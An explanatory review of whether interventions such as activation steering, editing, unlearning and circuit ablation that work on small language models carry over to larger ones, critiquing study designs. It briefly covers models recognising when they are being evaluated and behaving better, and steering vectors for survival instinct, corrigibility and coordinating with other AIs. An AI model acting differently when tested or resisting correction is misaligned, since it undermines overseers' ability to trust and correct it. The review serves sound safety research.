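# Do small-model demonstrations overstate how controllable large models are?

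## Four ways to change a model, and how a small-model result can mislead

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Researchers can change what a trained model does by altering its weights, the numbers set during training, or its activations, the numbers the network computes for each input. Control means deliberately changing a model's behaviour or knowledge in either of these ways. Rewording a prompt can also change the answer, but it doesn't directly alter the weights or activations.

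Most demonstrations of control come from models far smaller than the ones people commonly use. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters (another word for weights) tends to flatter its users, and a team adds something to its activations that stops the flattery in 80 of 100 test conversations. In a model a hundred times larger, the same method might work equally often. It might work less often if the larger network has more ways to produce the same flattering answer, or more often if the larger network represents flattery more distinctly. The test may also have been too easy, in which case 80 overstates how well the method works even on the small model.

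Roughly, a small model has up to 10 billion parameters and a large one has tens of billions or more. Frontier models are the strongest systems from the leading laboratories, which mostly keep the models' sizes secret.

### What a transformer is made of

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In their survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running vector at each token position as a shared channel, from which every layer reads and to which every layer adds. Researchers call it the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer performs a sum:

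new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Several attention heads running in parallel produce the attention output. A head copies information from one token position to another. For example, it can copy information about a name to the position of a later pronoun that refers to it. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then transforms the vector at each position separately, and often supplies stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

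Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can estimate how much one head contributed to a logit, and can also try to control the model by adding a vector that no component produced.

Larger models have more attention heads to search. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads, according to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023).

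Researchers often ablate a component to learn what it does. They replace its output with zero, an average, or its value on another input, and observe what changes. If the model can no longer do a task, the task depended on that component. If nothing changes, the result is less conclusive, because another component may have compensated.

Single neurons are poor units for this work because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to split the activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature matches something a person can name, such as praise or the colour red, and a researcher can turn it up or down. Barez and colleagues caution that many of the extracted features may have no causal effect on what the model does.

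Models also differ in how far their training has gone. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has been trained further to answer requests and usually to refuse some of them. Comparing a small base model with a large instruction-tuned one therefore varies both size and training. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested 17 models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters and included both kinds to see whether their results depended on the stage of training.

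### Steering, editing, unlearning and circuit-based intervention

To steer a model, a researcher adds a steering vector to its residual stream while it runs, which pushes its behaviour in one direction. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then agrees that it is probably just stress as soon as the patient objects. Adding a vector that represents keeping to one's assessment can make the assistant less likely to give way. Steering doesn't change the weights, so the effect lasts only while the researcher keeps adding the vector.

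Editing changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about a particular fact. For example, if a company has appointed a new chief executive since the model was trained, the model may still name the old one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, describes the aim as a precise modification that generalizes in the desired way and disturbs other knowledge as little as possible. The edited model should name the new executive however a user phrases the question, and still name the right people at other companies.

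Unlearning means removing knowledge or an ability from a model while trying to preserve everything else. For example, a model that learned a private person's home address from its training text should no longer be able to give the address after unlearning, but it should still be able to answer questions about the town. Other common targets are copyrighted text and knowledge useful for making weapons. Sharkey and colleagues treat unlearning as an easier kind of editing, because it only has to delete a piece of knowledge, not replace it.

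Circuit-based intervention begins with finding a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of the model's performance on one task. Researchers can then switch parts of the circuit off, strengthen them or alter them. For example, if a model that ranks job applications scores them differently according to the applicant's first name, a researcher could trace the attention heads through which the name affects the score and switch off only those heads.

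Barez and colleagues point out that even when researchers have identified a mechanism and confirmed by experiment that it causes a behaviour, they may still be unable to control that behaviour reliably. Finding a circuit in a small model therefore doesn't show that a large model can be controlled. Researchers would still have to show that intervening on the circuit works and that a usable circuit exists in the larger model.

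### Measures of success

Researchers may base a claim that an intervention works on any of several measurements. The target effect is the change they wanted, such as flattering users less, giving the new executive's name, or no longer revealing an address. Side effects are any other changes, such as errors about related facts or less fluent writing overall. Generalization is how far the change extends beyond the examples used to produce it. Persistence is how well the change survives later events, such as further training or a long conversation.

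A single model can show one of these without another. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors taken from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, which is a strong target effect with weak generalization. The effects of safety training, the further training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, may not persist, since more training on unrelated tasks can bring back the behaviour it had suppressed. Sharkey and colleagues cite work by Miller and colleagues (2024) which implies that a circuit can closely match a model's average performance on a task and still be a poor guide to any individual example.

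There is no reason to expect the measures to change together as models grow. Editing a fact might work as well in a large model as in a small one and do less damage to other facts, yet the large model might more often fail to infer what follows from the edit. Another large model might appear to have lost a piece of knowledge on every ordinary test, then regain it after a few steps of training. Whether control "scales" in such cases depends on the measure, so a paper that reports only the target effect leaves most of the question unanswered.

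### How the small-model figure misleads

An intervention may really lose strength as models grow. Showing this requires testing the same method in the same way at several sizes, with the intervention's strength and layer chosen so that the models are comparable. A high figure from one small model and a low figure from one large model are not enough. Few studies make this comparison. In reviewing earlier work on steering, Wu and colleagues name only one systematic comparison across sizes, by Ali and colleagues (2025), which found that a common steering method became less effective in bigger models.

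The small-model figure may also have been too high for the small model itself. This happens easily when researchers choose the best of many candidates and then score it on the same data, because part of what makes a candidate look best is luck. Wu and colleagues measured the effect in one model by looking for single neurons that respond to one concept and little else. They used a score called d′, which is the distance between two sets of responses in units of their spread. It fell from about 6 on the sentences used to pick the neurons to about 2 on fresh sentences, where several concepts scored below the level that meaningless pseudo-concepts reached.

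Although the score measures how selectively neurons respond rather than how well a model can be controlled, anyone who picks a steering vector or a set of heads can make the same mistake. A retest of the small model would give 2 instead of 6. But if one team published the 6, and another team used a stricter test and got 2 for a large model, two thirds of the effect would wrongly seem to disappear with size.

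Easy tasks inflate results in much the same way. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "streetlight interpretability" for researchers' deliberate choice of tasks that are simple to define and study. They say successes on these tasks give a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be. Attempts on less convenient tasks have gone less well. If a method does worse on a realistic task in a large model than on a convenient task in a small one, the difference may well be due more to the task than to the model's size.

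Sometimes nobody has tried the method on a large model. The small-model paper is then accurate, but the reader is wrong to extrapolate from it. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a finding about one model holds for another. Trott compared models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with several training runs of each, and looked for heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at about the same point in training in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably. So a researcher might reasonably expect to find the same kind of component in another model but would have to search for it again, though this evidence comes only from models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

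Some of a large model's behaviour does not exist in a small one. Lieberum and colleagues gave three sizes of Chinchilla four-option questions and scored the letter each model chose. The versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters got 25% and 26% right, about what guessing would give, while the version with 70 billion got 68%. The researchers suspect that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not that the task is inherently hard for a network. Whatever the cause, studying the two smaller versions could not have shown how the largest one picks a letter, or how to interfere with it.

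Readers can expect too much control over a large model either because control really declines with size or because the small-model figure was inflated, but only the decline is an effect of size. Correcting an inflated figure requires a better test of the small model. If nobody has tested the large model, it could be harder to control, easier, or about the same, and finding out requires an experiment.

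### The sizes that researchers study

GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, is still in regular use. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), a study of how well circuit methods recover the true mechanism, used it for three standard tasks and a four-layer toy network for another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia suited the study because its training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each token occurred in it. Small models also need little compute, which makes it practical to run them thousands of times, and a shared test model lets one group check another's work. Using small models is sensible for studying methods, but it leaves little research on larger ones.

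The upper end consists of open models with about 70 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. Anyone can download them, but *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most academic laboratories cannot afford experiments on the biggest open models. Software is a further obstacle. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) presents tools that read and steer models of up to 70 billion parameters spread over several processors, and says that such work on large models was "effectively not possible" before. That is an overstatement, because the work was possible, though few groups paid for it. Lieberum and colleagues had already traced part of a circuit in Chinchilla in 2023, and Wu and colleagues had steered models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, storing the weights at lower precision.

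Beyond that size, the obstacle is permission, because all four interventions need access to weights or activations, and the companies that own frontier models seldom give outsiders either. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. METR could read the model's raw written reasoning, which is more than ordinary customers get, but nobody can ablate a head through such an interface.

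Outside access has since widened a little. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, one of which, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Goodfire is to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work and judges that the programme as a whole falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. For most methods of control, outsiders therefore still have to extrapolate to frontier models from models whose weights they can download.

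## Comparing an intervention across model sizes

Suppose a team reports that a steering vector changed 40 of 100 answers in a model with 7 billion parameters and only 24 of 100 in a model with 70 billion. Steering may weaken with size, but any of several other differences could produce this gap even if the models were equally easy to steer. The team may have applied the vector more strongly in one model, or at a different depth, or tuned the method more carefully on the smaller model. Its measure of success may have favoured the smaller model, and the two models may have been trained on different data.

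Published trends conflict. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports that steering had an average effect about 3.4 times as large in the biggest of five Pythia models (6.9 billion parameters) as in the smallest (160 million). In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026), however, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model tended to beat the 32-billion one in 14 of 16 combinations of concept and steering method. Smaller Llama 2 models also tended to beat larger ones in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali and colleagues, 2025).

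### Strength

In symbols, steering adds a multiple of a direction d to the residual-stream vector h:

h' = h + α·d

The raw coefficient α sets how many multiples of d are added to the residual stream. The effect on the model depends on how large that addition is relative to the vector already there, and the lengths of both d and that vector vary from model to model. The residual stream vector also gets longer with depth, and *Angular Steering* (2025) reports exponential growth in every model it covers.

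In a hypothetical small model, the residual stream has length 50 and the steering direction has length 10, so a raw coefficient of 1 displaces the residual stream by 20% of its length. In a hypothetical large model, the lengths are 200 and 24, so the same coefficient displaces it by 12%. If 2 of 100 answers change for every 1% of displacement in both models, 40 answers will change in the small model and 24 in the large one. A team comparing the two would report a decline that comes entirely from measuring the intervention by its raw coefficient instead of by percentage displacement.

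The remedy is to set the strength as a fraction of the residual stream's own length:

h' = h + c·‖h‖·d/‖d‖

‖h‖ and ‖d‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Dividing d by its length leaves a direction of length 1, and multiplying by ‖h‖ scales it to the model, so c = 0.2 means a 20% displacement in every model. In the example, that adds a vector of length 10 to the small model and one of length 40 to the large model. The large model would need a raw coefficient of about 1.67 to get the same result. Wu and colleagues, Raj's *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) and *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) all use versions of this measure. The example's invented percentages are realistic. Across the Qwen3 models that Wu and colleagues examined, the length of the raw direction varied between 12% and 27% of the residual stream's, with no steady relation to model size.

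Raw units can also greatly exaggerate a difference between models. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents that use tools. In both Gemma-3-12B and one test of Qwen2.5-7B, the agent needed a little over 60% of the chat strength to reach half the full effect. In raw units, the agent needed 886 less than chat in Gemma and 12 less in Qwen, because Gemma's scale ran to 4,096 while no other model's went beyond 77.

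Pushing two models by the same fraction still doesn't guarantee that they are treated equally, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A model's own activations may vary a great deal along one direction and hardly at all along another. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) measured how far activations moved without steering when a prompt demonstrated a task properly instead of in scrambled form. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times as long in a Llama model. Vectors only as long as the natural change did almost nothing. So a 20% push may take two models far outside their usual range, but one farther than the other.

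Even with a good unit, comparing models at one strength isn't enough, because the effect doesn't keep growing as strength increases. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived the reason in a simplified model and checked the pattern in eleven real ones. Steering toward a concept raises the scores of many related words at different rates. At first most of these words become more probable, but the fastest-rising ones eventually take nearly all the probability. The probability of most words therefore rises, peaks and falls, and the strength at which it peaks depends on the context. When Wu and colleagues added a Paris direction to Llama-3.1-8B at c = 0.2, the model wrote a fluent story with the Eiffel Tower in it, but at c = 0.35 it repeated "Parisian" over and over.

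A comparison at a single strength may test one model below its most effective strength and the other above it. In Pinto's tests of Llama-3.1-8B, steering had 7% as much effect on the agent as in chat at one strength and 111% as much at another. The ranking of two model sizes can also reverse as strength changes. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), all eight instruction-tuned models of 4 billion parameters or more reached high accuracy at strengths between 0.5 and 1.0, while most of the smaller ones needed higher strengths. Testing only at 1.0 would have made many small models look unsteerable.

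### Layer

Large models usually have more layers, so "the same layer" can mean the same layer number or the same relative depth. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compares sparse-autoencoder features for refusal at layer 20 of two Gemma-2 models. In the 2-billion-parameter model, 12 of 100 features failed to reach the target effect at any strength tested, against 2 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model. The larger model may be easier to steer, but the difference in relative depth could explain the gap on its own. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and not quite halfway through the larger one's 42, and in the smaller model the failure rate rose from 12% at layer 20 to 27% at layer 22.

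Steering each model at the same fraction of its depth helps but doesn't solve the problem. Raj searched every layer of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of them, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5. These models hardly differ in size, so a rule such as "steer at the middle layer" would have put Qwen2.5 at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to scale. The best depth also depends on the target. Billa tried to make Gemma-2-2B answer "Paris" instead of "London". Steering at layer 13 of 26 left the text unchanged, while steering at layer 22 produced text that placed Big Ben in Paris.

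### What counts as an effect

Many studies measure how much an intervention raises the probability of a chosen word, which depends heavily on how probable the word was to begin with. Suppose an intervention adds 1 to a word's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that it comes next divided by the probability that it doesn't. A word that starts at 1% rises to about 3%, one that starts at 30% rises to 54%, and one that starts at 95% rises to 98%. If a larger model already assigns the target word a higher probability, it can therefore look much more or much less steerable than a smaller one, even when the intervention changes the log-odds by the same amount in both.

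Billa's rising trend is based on this kind of measure, along with raw steering vectors. The averages for the five Pythia models, from smallest to largest, were 0.011, 0.038, 0.022, 0.030 and 0.037. Almost the whole rise comes between 160 million and 410 million parameters, so a study that started at 410 million would have found no overall rise.

Changing the answer format can matter as much as changing the model size. Raj chose steering settings using two-option questions, then tested them on free-form writing, which another model scored from 0 to 4. Steering against flattery lowered the flattery score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. Steering on hallucination had worked on the two-option questions, but in free-form writing both directions raised the score slightly, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Different measures of unlearning also often give conflicting results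 for the same model.

How answers are categorized can reverse a comparison. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied models that give up a correct answer when a user objects. Some switch to a wrong answer and others withdraw their answer without giving a new one, and counting both as the same outcome could change which condition came out worse. They also found that running a model in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic changed about one label in ten. Researchers often lower the precision to fit a large model into memory, so precision can easily vary along with size.

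### Choosing the settings

Researchers have to search for a good operating point, the layer and strength at which they apply a vector, and this search can bias a comparison in either direction. If a team finds the best operating point for a 7-billion-parameter model and reuses it on a 70-billion-parameter model, it underrates the larger model. If it searches separately for each model but scores them on the same examples it used for the search, it overrates both, especially the one for which it tried more settings or had fewer examples.

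To avoid inflating the measured gain, researchers can choose the operating point on one set of examples and score it, unchanged, on another. Raj did this for seven behaviours and ended up with 109 settings. The average gain was 0.125 on the examples used for choosing and 0.124 on the new ones, so the inflation can be negligible with a few hundred examples per behaviour.

The side effects were less stable. Raj had also required that no setting lower the model's score by more than 1 percentage point on any of three general tests. Of 24 settings that met this limit at first, only 9 kept their effect and still met the limit on fresh data. With a 3-point limit, 40 of 55 did. Raj notes that cautious statistics may explain part of the failure at 1 point, but a team that checked only the target effect on fresh data would have missed the problem.

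### Models in one family

Models in the same family, such as Qwen3 or Llama, can differ in more than size, although researchers often compare them in the hope that only size differs. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 28, 28, 36, 36, 40 and 64 layers for the six dense models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The two smallest have the same depth and differ in other dimensions, while the step from 14 to 32 billion parameters adds 24 layers. Models with up to 4 billion parameters use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors into scores, and the larger models use two separate matrices. The attention design also differs between models, and the developers predicted the best learning rate and batch size for each one.

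The later stages of training vary even more. The Qwen Team trained the smaller chat models partly by distillation, teaching them to imitate the outputs of larger ones. Aamir and Bin Adil don't count the smaller Llama models in their study as independent evidence, because those models derive from the 8-billion-parameter one. If a steering vector for refusal works better in a small distilled model than in its large teacher, the cause may be how the small model learned to refuse rather than its size. Readers usually can't check, because released weights don't show how much data and compute went into each size, as *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out.

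A few model families come closer to a controlled experiment. Pythia models of every size were trained on the same data in the same order, and PolyPythias repeats the training with different random seeds (*Open-sci-ref-0.02*, 2025), so researchers can measure how much models of the same size differ by chance. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) introduces Celerity, five models from 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters that share their data and training method. But the largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters, so the best-controlled families stop at about the smallest size that counts as large.

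Several of these problems occur together in Deshpande and colleagues' comparison of two OLMo-2 models. They applied the same ten raw coefficients to both models, and in the main experiments they added the vector at every layer, so the deeper 32-billion-parameter model received more additions. Their score combined steering success with coherence and variety, but the 7-billion-parameter model also led on success alone. In statistical tests, the smaller model was clearly better in 8 of the 16 combinations and the larger one in 2. Deshpande and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models they used, and two checkpoints couldn't support a much broader one.

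### Seventeen models from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters

Wu and colleagues (August 2026) made the most thorough attempt to separate these causes. For each concept, such as Paris, Einstein or piano, they averaged the residual stream over roughly three to eight sentences about it and subtracted the average over ten neutral sentences. They then added the resulting direction while the model continued neutral prompts.

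The first comparison applied the method without corrections, using raw vectors, one raw coefficient and one fixed layer, and measured the effect by the probability of the target's first token. In the Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the effect rose steadily with size. From this result alone, one could have concluded that models become more steerable as they grow.

The corrected version used the formula with c and measured a contrast instead of the first-token probability. For Paris, the contrast was how much the push raised the log-probability of words such as "France" and "Eiffel" compared with words related to Tokyo. A concept such as Paris passed if its own direction raised the contrast, the Tokyo direction reversed it, and random directions did neither. They tried three depths and five strengths, chose the best combination on three quarters of the 24 concepts, and scored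 it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this with each quarter held out in turn, so that every concept was scored.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed operating point | Pass rate, held-out choice | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.50 | 0.71 | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 17.2 |
| 4B | 0.25 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| 8B | 0.50 | 0.79 | 13.2 |
| 14B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 13.1 |

The fixed point was two thirds of the way through each model, at c = 1. When the researchers instead chose the point using held-out concepts, it was about 80% of the way through every model, and most concepts passed at every size. The fixed-point column alone would suggest an erratic collapse. The two columns come from different procedures, so individual pairs aren't strictly comparable. The last column gives the average change in the log-probability contrast at the point chosen using held-out concepts.

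A line fitted to the effects rises by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73, and Wu and colleagues conclude that they can detect no trend. They report that the apparent rise disappears if any one of three faults is corrected (raw units, the first-token measure or a fixed operating point). Their published breakdown shows this directly only for the measure, because all four combinations of units and operating point already use the contrast instead of the first-token measure. With raw units and a fixed operating point, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62, which only just includes zero.

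Finding no detectable trend doesn't show that size makes no difference. Going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters takes about four and a half doublings, so the upper end of the main interval would mean a rise of 3.3 over that range, on an average effect of about 12. The researchers estimate that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

Their interval is probably also too narrow, because it comes from resampling the concepts and doesn't allow for chance differences between training runs. Those differences look large, since the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 17.2 and the next larger model scored 6.9. An ordinary regression that treats each of the five models' averages as one observation gives an interval of roughly −4 to +4 per doubling of model size, which is compatible with a steep rise or a steep fall.

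Wu and colleagues found steering effects clearly above zero in all five models of 24 to 72 billion parameters: 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B, 7.1 in Qwen2.5-72B, 5.5 in Mistral-Small-24B, 4.9 in Qwen3-32B and 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B. Four of these figures are low compared with the range of 6.9 to 29.4 in the twelve smaller models, and within the Llama family the effect drops from 11.0 at 8 billion parameters to 4.5 at 70 billion. This could be a real decline, or it could result from the search, which covered only two depths and three strengths for the large models and left out the weakest setting, c = 0.25. The researchers don't claim a trend, which the data wouldn't support.

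Lower precision is a less likely explanation for most of these models. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic gave similar effects, 4.9 and 4.3. But the researchers used 4-bit precision for the models that didn't fit on one processor, and this comparison didn't include 4-bit precision.

The concepts are also simple. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average effect was 20.4 for objects, 17.4 for people and 14.6 for cities, but only 7.5 for abstractions such as freedom and justice. Making a model mention Paris is also very different from making it honest. The contrast doesn't test whether the text stays readable, either. Llama-3.1-8B's output became repetitive at c = 0.35, and the search on the large models used only strengths of 0.5 or higher. Text breaks down at different strengths depending on the concept and model, but some of the measured effects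 may well come from settings too strong for practical use.

### The minimum design

A fair test of whether control weakens with size needs at least four or five model sizes trained on the same data by the same method, preferably with several training runs of each. The number of models, not the number of prompts, limits how precisely researchers can estimate the slope of control against size. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling studies, includes a checklist covering how many models the researchers trained, at which sizes, on what data, and how they fitted the curve, and few steering comparisons would do well on every item.

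Before running anything, researchers should write down the main measure and the smallest slope that would matter. Aamir and Bin Adil published their hypotheses and thresholds in advance. As a positive control, they also checked that their method could find a direction certain to exist, the one that separates conversations in which a user objects from those in which nobody does. The method found that direction perfectly in all eight models, so when it failed to find another direction in a small model, the procedure was unlikely to be at fault.

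Researchers should search equally thoroughly for the best intervention setting in every model. The search should cover the same range of relative depths and strengths, and extend further for any model whose best setting falls at the edge of that range. Researchers should choose settings on one set of examples and score them on another. A control intervention of equal size, such as adding a random direction, shows how much of the effect any disturbance of that size would have produced.

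Editing, unlearning and switching off parts of a circuit have no residual-stream fraction to hold equal, but they all reduce some of a model's other abilities, so Raj's limit on lost ability would work for each of them. The researchers could allow every model to lose, say, 3 points on tests of everything that should stay the same, and compare the largest target effect each model reaches within that limit. They could then use fresh examples to test whether the effect generalizes, and train the models a little further to see whether it lasts.

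Pythia and Celerity allow such an experiment only at the lower end of the size range. Up to 70 billion parameters, the practical substitute is to compare a small and a large model from each of several families. *Saying, Not Knowing* does this for the damage from low precision in six families of smaller models. If the larger model were harder to control in nearly every pair, one developer's peculiarities couldn't explain the result, but a practice shared by many developers still could, such as distilling their small models from their large ones.

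## Steering small and large models

Most comparisons of steering across model sizes use contrastive activation addition or a close variant. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues developed the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), using chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Other researchers have since tried it on models with up to 70 billion parameters, and some found that it had less effect in the larger models, while others found that it had just as much effect with stronger steering.

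### Contrastive activation addition

An earlier method made a steering vector by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt. According to Panickssery and colleagues, this method failed on some behaviours and depended too much on the prompt. They used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one.

Suppose researchers want a vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. One of their questions is whether the model would consent to a change that made it use more slang. Answer A is yes and answer B is no. They give the model the question twice, followed by "A" the first time and "B" the second, and each time record the residual stream vector at the letter's position in one layer. Then they subtract the second vector from the first.

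The difference reflects consent as opposed to refusal, but it also reflects the letter A as opposed to the letter B, along with peculiarities of the question. So they repeat the procedure for every question and average the differences. If consent is answer A in about half the questions and answer B in the rest, the effect of the letter cancels out, and most of the peculiarities do too. In symbols:

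v = (1/N) · Σ [a(question, matching answer) − a(question, other answer)]

N is the number of questions and a is the residual stream at the answer letter. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of v at the same layer, at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. When they added twice the flattery vector to Llama 2 7B and asked whether people should eat only dessert, it called this a great idea. When they subtracted the same amount, it explained that desserts are high in sugar and fat.

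For scoring, they used 50 new questions in the same two-option format and averaged the probability that the model gave to the matching letter. They also had GPT-4 rate longer answers from 1 to 10. In the 13-billion-parameter model, multipliers of −1 and +1 gave these probabilities:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | Instruction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
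| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Flattery | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The last column shows the unsteered model with a standing instruction to display the behaviour. Adding the vector raised the score for six of the seven behaviours and slightly lowered it for flattery. Steering outperformed the instruction on four behaviours. Large multipliers made the model's longer answers worse, so the researchers used only a narrow range of multipliers. The test questions had the same format as those used to produce the vector, which is about the easiest case for the method.

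### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali and colleagues applied the method to the chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. A typical question asks for help with stealing money and offers a choice between a refusal and some tips. They steered at one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusal. The change was smaller in the larger models, and they fitted a curve to it:

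y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

Here y is the largest effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives about 0.21 for the 7-billion-parameter model, 0.09 for the 13-billion one and 0.08 for the 70-billion one. About 92% of the fall occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. The roughly fivefold increase from 13 to 70 billion lowers the effect by only one more percentage point.

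The researchers fitted a curve with three adjustable numbers to three model sizes. Such a curve can pass exactly through almost any three points that fall at a slowing rate, so the close fit is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts a change of 166 percentage points, which is impossible. For larger models, it flattens out at 0.08, so even if the formula were right, a frontier model would be about as steerable as Llama 2 70B.

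Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the vector because they do more computation after it is added. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through each model, which leaves roughly 19 layers in the smallest model, 24 in the middle one and 48 in the largest. If the later layers weakened the vector's effect, the biggest drop should come between 13 and 70 billion parameters, where the number of remaining layers doubles. In the fitted curve, nearly all of the drop comes below 13 billion parameters.

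The study also tests only refusal, which is an unusual behaviour because safety training had already pushed these models towards it. In all three sizes, steering away from refusal worked better than steering towards it. A model that already refuses nearly everything can't refuse much more. The researchers also didn't vary the steering strength, and they suggest trying a larger vector as one of the first next steps for bigger models.

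### Tests at several strengths

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, describes a small test on Google's Gemma 3 models that varied the steering strength. The steering vector came from a single sentence about the caracara, a bird of prey, completed once with "owl" and once with "hawk". Anthropic's model Claude ran the test for the author, asking each Gemma model what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) and counting how often "owl" appeared in the answers as the strength increased. The models were also given five simple programming problems at each strength to measure the damage from steering.

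The steering window in this test is the range of strengths at which a model gives the wrong answer but can still write code. It was narrower in larger models, and the largest models became incoherent before they began to answer "owl". The window also narrowed with size across the three smallest models on a question about a capital city and another about a planet.

The author presents the result as a warning sign that calls for better experiments. The steering worked worse than expected even in absolute terms. The author thinks this is most likely because a specific false fact is unusually hard to instil, though inexperience may have contributed. Larger models may also store a fact in more places. One commenter on the post recommended steering at more layers and asking more varied questions. The commenter had tested a different method, which steers through the weights, on Gemma 3 models from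 270 million to 12 billion parameters and saw no clear limit. The choice of question is also a problem, because a small model may not have learned what a caracara is. The vector would then only have to shift a guess, while in a large model it has to override knowledge.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested, which matters because it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. The researchers built a steering vector from 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair presenting a task as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an evaluator. They tried strengths of up to 1, at which the vector is as long as the model's average activation. GPT-5.4 then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how openly the model stated that it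 was being tested.

Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average score by up to about 0.7 in Olmo3-7B but only about 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. The largest rise in Qwen3-8B was about 1.5, while Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and returned empty answers at many combinations of layer and steering strength. The stage of training doesn't explain the difference between the two Olmo models. Heidari and colleagues steered four versions of each, from the base model to the finished reasoning model, and every 32B version had a weaker peak effect than every 7B version.

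Because the strengths are in comparable units, this is better evidence of a decline than the Llama 2 curve. However, the search for a layer covered a smaller share of the larger model. It ran from layer 0 to layer 28 of 32 in Olmo3-7B, but only from layer 22 to layer 40 of 64 in Olmo3-32B, so it would have missed a better layer outside that range. The test also provides little evidence about steering a model away from evaluation awareness, which is what a laboratory would want to do, because at least 93.9% of each model's unsteered answers already scored 0, leaving almost nothing to reduce.

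### Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters

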